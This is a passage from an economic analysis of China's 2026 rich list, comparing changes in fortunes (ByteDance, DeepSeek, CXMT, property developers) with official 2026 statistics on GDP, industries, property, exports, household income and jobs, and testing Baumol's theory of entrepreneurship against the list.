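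Liang may be closer than the table suggests. At the price of DeepSeek's second funding round, his fortune would be about 430 billion yuan, and the growth he needs would drop to 18% a year. That is still fast for a company whose valuation already assumes profits it has yet to earn. One of these three people could well get there by 2031. For Hoogewerf to be right, Zhang must succeed, and either two of these three must get there or someone else must overtake them.

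The ten-year forecast will come true only if the tenth-largest fortune reaches a trillion yuan. The threshold for the top ten is now 205 billion yuan, so it would have to grow 17% a year for a decade. It was 30 billion dollars, or about 194 billion yuan, in 2021 and has since risen by a little over 1% a year.

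## How the list compares with China's economic figures for 2026

China's economy grew 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026 and 4.6% in the first nine months, while the list's total wealth grew 7%. The two rates are close only by chance. The list's total fell by about a third between 2021 and 2024, then rose 42% the next year. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, did not shrink year on year in any quarter of that period, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Second Quarter*.

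The list's total is therefore a poor guide to growth. But Hoogewerf's claim of a "two-speed economy" is about industries, and the official figures for individual industries support it better than the totals do.

### Three ways a fortune can grow

A larger fortune can reflect any of these:

- New output: Hengli builds ships at a yard that had gone bankrupt.
- A higher price for expected future profits: investors value ByteDance at about 12 times its earnings, up from 8 at most in 2025.
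- Income moved from others: CXMT charges more for the same memory chips, and phone makers such as Xiaomi pay the difference.

Only the ships clearly add to economic growth. Official growth rates measure the change in value added at constant prices, where value added is an industry's output minus the goods and services it used up. A rise in ByteDance's valuation adds nothing because it involves no production. Higher chip prices raise the chip industry's value added at current prices and lower that of Chinese phone makers, so the national total changes only if the customer is abroad. Even then, the constant-price figures exclude the price rise.

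Owners also receive only part of an industry's value added, so a company can add a lot to GDP for years before it makes anyone rich. The statistics bureau divides value added into workers' pay, taxes on production, depreciation and business surplus. CXMT's depreciation of 24.7 billion yuan in 2025 counted towards value added, while its shareholders earned 1.9 billion yuan.

Expected profits explain a large part of the biggest gains on the 2026 list. Zhang Yiming of ByteDance and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek account for 480 billion of the 1.18 trillion yuan gained by the top ten gainers, or about two fifths. ByteDance's profit fell in the first half of the year, and DeepSeek has not reported a profit.

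### A wider gap than in 2025

The table compares growth in the first nine months of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 figures come from 中国网's *国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026), a report on the statistics bureau's press conference. Most of the 2025 figures come from Xin's *China's economy grows 5.2% in first three quarters*. The 2025 property data come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Investment in Real Estate Development for January-September 2025*, and the retail sales data come from the same bureau, cited under its Chinese name as 国家统计局 (2025).

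| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | +5.2% | +4.6% |
| High-tech manufacturing | +9.6% | +14.3% |
| All industrial output | +6.2% | +5.3% |
| Exports, in yuan | +7.1% | +16.4% |
| Retail sales of goods and meals | +4.3% (to October) | +1.1% |
| Property investment | −13.9% | −20.6% |

High-tech manufacturing and exports sped up while retail sales and property weakened. The split therefore widened in the year Hoogewerf noticed it, and it reflects more than share prices. Part of the retail slowdown is probably temporary, because government subsidies for trading in old cars and appliances had lifted sales in 2025.

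In official figures, the property industry's value added fell only 0.4% in the third quarter, EconoTimes reports, although developers were investing a fifth less than a year earlier. The fall was small because the property industry in GDP also includes estate agents, building managers and the housing that families provide for themselves by living in homes they own, all of which continue when developers stop buying land. Most of the building work counts as construction, where value added fell 4.0% in the first half of the year.

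Chinese property developers' investment fell from 13.76 trillion yuan in 2021 to 8.28 trillion in 2025, and 城市财经's *房地产，要破“双8”了* (2026) forecasts about 7 trillion for 2026. Sales of new property fell from a peak of 18.19 trillion yuan to 8.39 trillion in 2025.

Families are still buying homes, but more of them are buying second-hand. Second-hand sales, from which developers earn nothing, rose 10.7% to 617 million square metres in the first nine months of 2026, more than the 565 million of new property sold. The deposits and advance payments that developers once used to buy land fell 14.8%, and bank loans to developers fell 33.1%, according to 国家统计局's *1-9月全国房地产开发投资同比下降20.6%* (2026).

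Sales of new homes fell 13.7% by value and 13.8% by floor area, so the average price per square metre hardly changed. The average can stay flat while prices fall if a larger share of sales takes place in expensive cities. Managers of China State Construction, the country's largest builder, describe a slight recovery in the biggest cities, which would have this effect. The official index for second-hand homes, which tries to compare similar homes, fell every year from 2022 to 2025.

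Industrial profits rose 15.7% to 5.27 trillion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of about 715 billion. CXMT alone probably provided a sixth of that increase. Its quarterly results imply a profit of about 114 billion yuan by the end of August, up from almost nothing in 2025. Its share may be higher, since the official figure is profit before tax and CXMT's is what its shareholders earned after tax.

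### Industry by industry

The next table compares fortunes with official figures for comparable industries. Value added covers the third quarter for property, the first half for software, construction and retail, and nine months for the other industries. Where no recent profit figure exists for an industry, the table uses a large company's profit or the official figures for 2025.

| Industry | Fortunes | Value added | Profits | Jobs |
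| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and electronics | Up | +14.3% (high-tech manufacturing) | Up sharply at CXMT | Probably up |
| Software and AI | Up | +10.7% | Down at ByteDance | Unclear |
| Shipbuilding | Up | +10.2% (all equipment) | Up at Hengli | Probably up |
| Cars | Down at Geely | +10.2% (all equipment) | +0.6% in 2025 | Unclear |
| Chemicals and textiles | Up at Hengli, otherwise unclear | +5.7% (all manufacturing) | −7.3% and −12% in 2025 | Probably down |
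| Consumer goods and retail | Down | +3.7% (wholesale and retail) | Up at Nongfu Spring and Eastroc | Unclear |
| Property | Down | −0.4% | Probably down | Probably down |
| Construction | Probably few on the list | −4.0% | −24.8% at China State Construction | Down since 2021 |

The jobs column is the least certain, because the quarterly employment figures cover the whole workforce and not single industries.

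Changes in fortunes match the value-added figures most closely in chips, software and property. Software and property were almost the same size in the first half of 2026, at 4.13 and 4.14 trillion yuan, but only software was growing. Semiconductors overtook property by number of entries on Hurun's list the same year. Hoogewerf told Associated Press that, for the first time, the top 100 included no mainland developers, and that the only property names there were Hong Kong landlord families.

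The list diverges from the economic figures on consumer goods. Larger retailers sold 6.8% more food in the first nine months, yet nearly all the leading food and drink fortunes shrank. Investors paid less for companies that were still growing. Pork was different because its price fell 12.9%, even as China produced 3.2% more of it, according to 国家统计局's *前三季度经济运行总体平稳 高质量发展取得新成效* (2026). The founders of the pig farmer Muyuan lost 17% of their fortune, and shoppers kept some of that money through lower prices.

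Value added fell more in construction than in any other industry, but hardly anyone's place on the list depends on construction because the state owns the biggest builders. 华夏时报's *建筑市场持续收缩，中国建筑前三季度承压* (2026) reports that China State Construction earned 28.7 billion yuan on revenue of 1.34 trillion yuan in nine months. CXMT earned 132 billion yuan on a fifth of that revenue.

The list also misses some industries that are growing fast. Multiplying each industry's size by its growth rate gives its approximate share of GDP growth in the first half of 2026:

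| Industry | Growth | Share of GDP growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing | +5.5% | 30% |
| Information and software | +10.7% | 13% |
| Finance | +6.7% | 11% |
| Leasing and business services | +11.9% | 11% |
| Wholesale and retail | +3.7% | 8% |
| Construction | −4.0% | −5% |

Finance and business services together added more to growth than software did, but none of the prominent gains on the list came from either sector. Most large Chinese banks and insurers are state-controlled, and growth shows up in a ranking of private fortunes only where a few private owners hold large stakes.

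### Why the two groups moved apart

Worldwide spending on AI is the best explanation for the hardware fortunes. Liu reports that exports of integrated circuits rose 99.1% in the first nine months and exports of machinery and electronics rose 23.7%. Higher memory prices must explain a good part of the rise in chip exports, so the quantity shipped grew much less than their value. Owners of Taiwanese suppliers made similar gains without support from Beijing, which suggests that Chinese policy was not essential.

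Policy matters more for companies that sell chips in China. The Associated Press attributes the success of AI and electric vehicles to government support. State investors, for example, funded CXMT through its early losses. But similar support probably contributed to the price war among carmakers. State money can increase an industry's output while making it harder for anyone in it to get rich, and it gives the state a share of any success.

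Weak household demand accounts for much of the decline in property fortunes and some of the decline in consumer fortunes. Owners of small businesses told Associated Press that customers were cutting back, and the property slump has left many families poorer. The statistics bureau identified a continuing shortfall in domestic demand, according to EconoTimes' *China's GDP Grows 4.6% Through September as Investment Falls* (2026). Weak demand can't have been the main problem at Nongfu Spring, though, because the company's profit grew while it lost value.

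Nongfu's loss fits a shift in investors' preference from steady companies to ones that might grow faster, which would lower the share prices of steady companies. If such a shift was the main cause, consumer shares should recover when AI shares fall. Between the snapshot date and late October, Nongfu rose 3% while CXMT lost about a quarter of its peak value. But two companies over eight weeks are weak evidence, and Zhong Shanshan's other company, Wantai, fell 14% in the same period.

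These causes probably each explain a different group of fortunes. Worldwide AI spending raised the value of Innolight and King Slide, while import replacement raised the value of Cambricon. Poor demand hurt developers. At ByteDance, Tencent and Nongfu, the price investors were willing to pay changed more than the business did. This last group includes the three largest fortunes Hurun recorded in 2025, so changes in its value have a large effect on headlines about the list.

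### A change of growth drivers or a K-shaped economy

Chinese officials describe the same figures as a shift from old industries to new ones. Mao Shengyong, deputy head of the statistics bureau, estimates that new growth drivers such as high-end manufacturing, the digital economy and modern services contributed more than 40% of growth in the first three quarters, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Lithium-ion battery output rose 39.5% and industrial robot output rose 29.1%.

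The 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how big these industries are. If they make up a quarter of the economy, they are growing about 7.4% a year and everything else about 3.7%. If they make up 40% of it, they are growing at the same rate as the rest. Either way, more than half of China's growth could be coming from other industries.

Investment figures are stronger evidence of a shift to new industries. Spending on new capacity rose 58.7% in electronic circuits, 20.2% in information services and 14.2% in integrated circuits, according to 新华社's *多领域数据勾勒前三季度经济运行图景* (2026). Wei Fucheng, a professor at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, told the agency that new industries were no longer a few isolated successes and had begun to take over more broadly. He also said that much of the growth in services comes from software and business services that support manufacturers.

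Guangzhou seems to be managing the shift from property to new industries. *广州：前三季度房地产开发投资同比下降8.8%* (门, 2026) reports that property investment there fell 8.8%, while investment rose 68.7% in software and information services and 37.9% in electronics manufacturing. Total investment in the city rose 0.6%. Its number of rich-list entries rose only from 60 to 61, which suggests that an investment boom in new industries doesn't quickly produce many new fortunes.

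Nationally, however, total investment fell 7.2%, and it fell 4.2% even without property. Manufacturers invested 2.1% less than a year earlier. Private investment outside property fell 6.7% in the same year that private fortunes reached a record. If new industries were replacing property fast enough, at least one of these figures should be rising.

Exports kept factories busy, but 城市财经 goes too far in concluding that they are carrying the economy while consumption and investment are too weak. Net exports contributed 1.6 percentage points of the 5.0% growth in 2025, according to 国家统计局's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). In 2026, however, imports grew 22.3%, faster than exports. The surplus in goods trade rose from about 6.24 trillion yuan to 6.46 trillion, an increase equal to only about 4% of the 5.7 trillion by which GDP grew at current prices. Higher import prices may hide a larger contribution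 at constant prices.

"K-shaped economy" describes 2026 better than a handover from old industries to new ones. Production is moving to new industries, as officials say, but investment and consumer spending have not followed. The two views differ mostly on what happens next, because a handover could look the same halfway through, when the old industries have shrunk and the new ones are still too small to replace them.

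### Household income, homes and jobs

Most families' incomes are growing at about the same rate as the economy. Disposable income per person rose 5.3% (4.4% after inflation) to 34,230 yuan in the first nine months. Wages also rose 5.3%, but income from property, which includes interest, dividends and rent, rose only 1.6%. The boom has brought families little extra income from what they own, though this figure excludes gains in share prices and so doesn't show whether they shared in the stock market's rise.

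The increase comes to about 1,720 yuan per person, or 2.4 trillion yuan for the whole population. The 1,529 entries on the list gained 2.1 trillion yuan in a year. The list's gain is far more concentrated, though the two sums aren't directly comparable, because families can spend their wages while the list's gain is mostly paper wealth that could vanish.

Homes matter more than shares to most families. A 2019 central bank survey found that homes made up about 59% of urban households' assets. Suppose an urban family of three has an average income and owns a flat worth 2 million yuan. Its income for the nine months was about 135,000 yuan, some 5,800 yuan more than a year earlier. If the flat lost 1% of its value, the family would be 20,000 yuan poorer. Losses like this would give families good reason to be careful with money even as their incomes rise, which would help to explain why income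 grew 5.3% but spending on goods and services grew only 2.6%.

Hurun and the Bank of East Asia reported in June 2026 that the number of wealthy households in China had fallen. The drop is consistent with falling home prices, since families with a few million yuan usually hold a much larger share of their wealth in housing than billionaires do. But the count appears to be for January 2025, twenty months before the rich list's snapshot and before much of the 2025 share rally, so it can't show that wealthy families lost money while billionaires gained in 2026.

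Urban unemployment averaged 5.2%, the same as in 2025. The survey counts anyone who worked at least an hour in the week as employed, so the rate would barely reflect builders who have switched to delivering meals for less money. The number of migrant workers in construction fell from about 56 million in 2021 to about 43 million in 2024, according to the statistics bureau's annual surveys.

AI and chip companies can't replace that many jobs directly. Cambricon, whose founder is tenth on the list, had about 1,000 employees at the end of 2024. Industry estimates from the early 2020s put China's chip workforce well below a million. Doubling that workforce would make up for fewer than one in ten of the construction jobs lost in those three years. Wholesale and retail employ tens of millions, so even a small drop there would also remove more jobs than a hiring boom in AI would add.

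The new industries do create work for other companies. China State Construction's new contracts for data centres more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, and it won more than 40 data-centre projects in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. It says chip factories and computing centres are more profitable to build than ordinary housing. Even so, its revenue from buildings fell 20.4%, or about 200 billion yuan.

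### Baumol's argument and the rich list

A 1990 article by William Baumol offers a more general explanation for the change in who gets rich. It divides what ambitious people do into three kinds: productive, such as innovation; unproductive, such as lobbying and lawsuits that redistribute existing wealth; and destructive, such as robbery and war. Baumol argued that a government can't do much to increase the number of entrepreneurs but can move them from one kind of activity to another by changing the rewards.

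One of Baumol's examples was imperial China, where an official career was the safest route to wealth and status. Talented people studied for the civil service examinations, and few of the country's many inventions became industries. Huxiu attributes the changes in the 2026 rich list to government support and higher share prices for technology companies, and to the borrowing limits on developers.

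The list records rewards, so it can confirm that technology founders now do better than property developers, but it provides little evidence of whether talented people changed what they were doing. The founders of Unitree and CXMT started before the property slump and may have become rich because conditions changed around them. Hengli's owners better fit Baumol's argument that rewards influence what entrepreneurs choose to do, since they moved from fibres and chemicals into ships in 2022. But shipowners' demand attracted them at least as much as policy did.

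The assumption of a fixed supply of entrepreneurs also remains untested, and Huxiu concedes that readers may dispute it. A 每日经济新闻 commentary on the 2026 list emphasises historical opportunities instead. Li Shufu started making refrigerator parts in 1984, the year a central document recognised the standing of township enterprises. Lei Jun founded Xiaomi as smartphones spread, and Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance as people began using the internet on their phones. Policy made Li's career possible, but Lei and Zhang benefited from a technology the Chinese government did not invent, which suggests that new technology can change rewards as much as new rules can.

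It is also unclear whether property was unproductive and chips are productive. Developers built homes for hundreds of millions of people, although some of their profit came from rising land prices and, at Evergrande, from fraud. Chip subsidies can attract people who are better at obtaining public money than at making anything. HSMC, a chip company in Wuhan, collected billions of yuan from local government and collapsed without producing a chip. By Baumol's reasoning, generous support should lead to more such cases, which would not appear on a list of successful founders.

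Huxiu reports stronger evidence that fortunes from one industry finance the next. Lei Jun's investment firm invested in the robot maker Unitree in 2021, and a subsidiary of the food-delivery group Meituan owns 6.8% of it. At the valuation implied by Wang Xingxing's fortune, Meituan's stake was worth about 16 billion yuan in September 2026. Money made from Chinese consumers thus helped create a robot fortune that is now larger than that of Meituan's founder, who fell out of the top 100 in 2026.

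Testing Baumol's argument properly would require data on people who never became rich. If the borrowing limits redirected talent, fewer graduates and experienced managers should have gone into property after 2020, and more into technology. The change should be larger in cities where developers had been most important. It should also be larger than in Taiwan, where technology fortunes also grew but no such limits applied.
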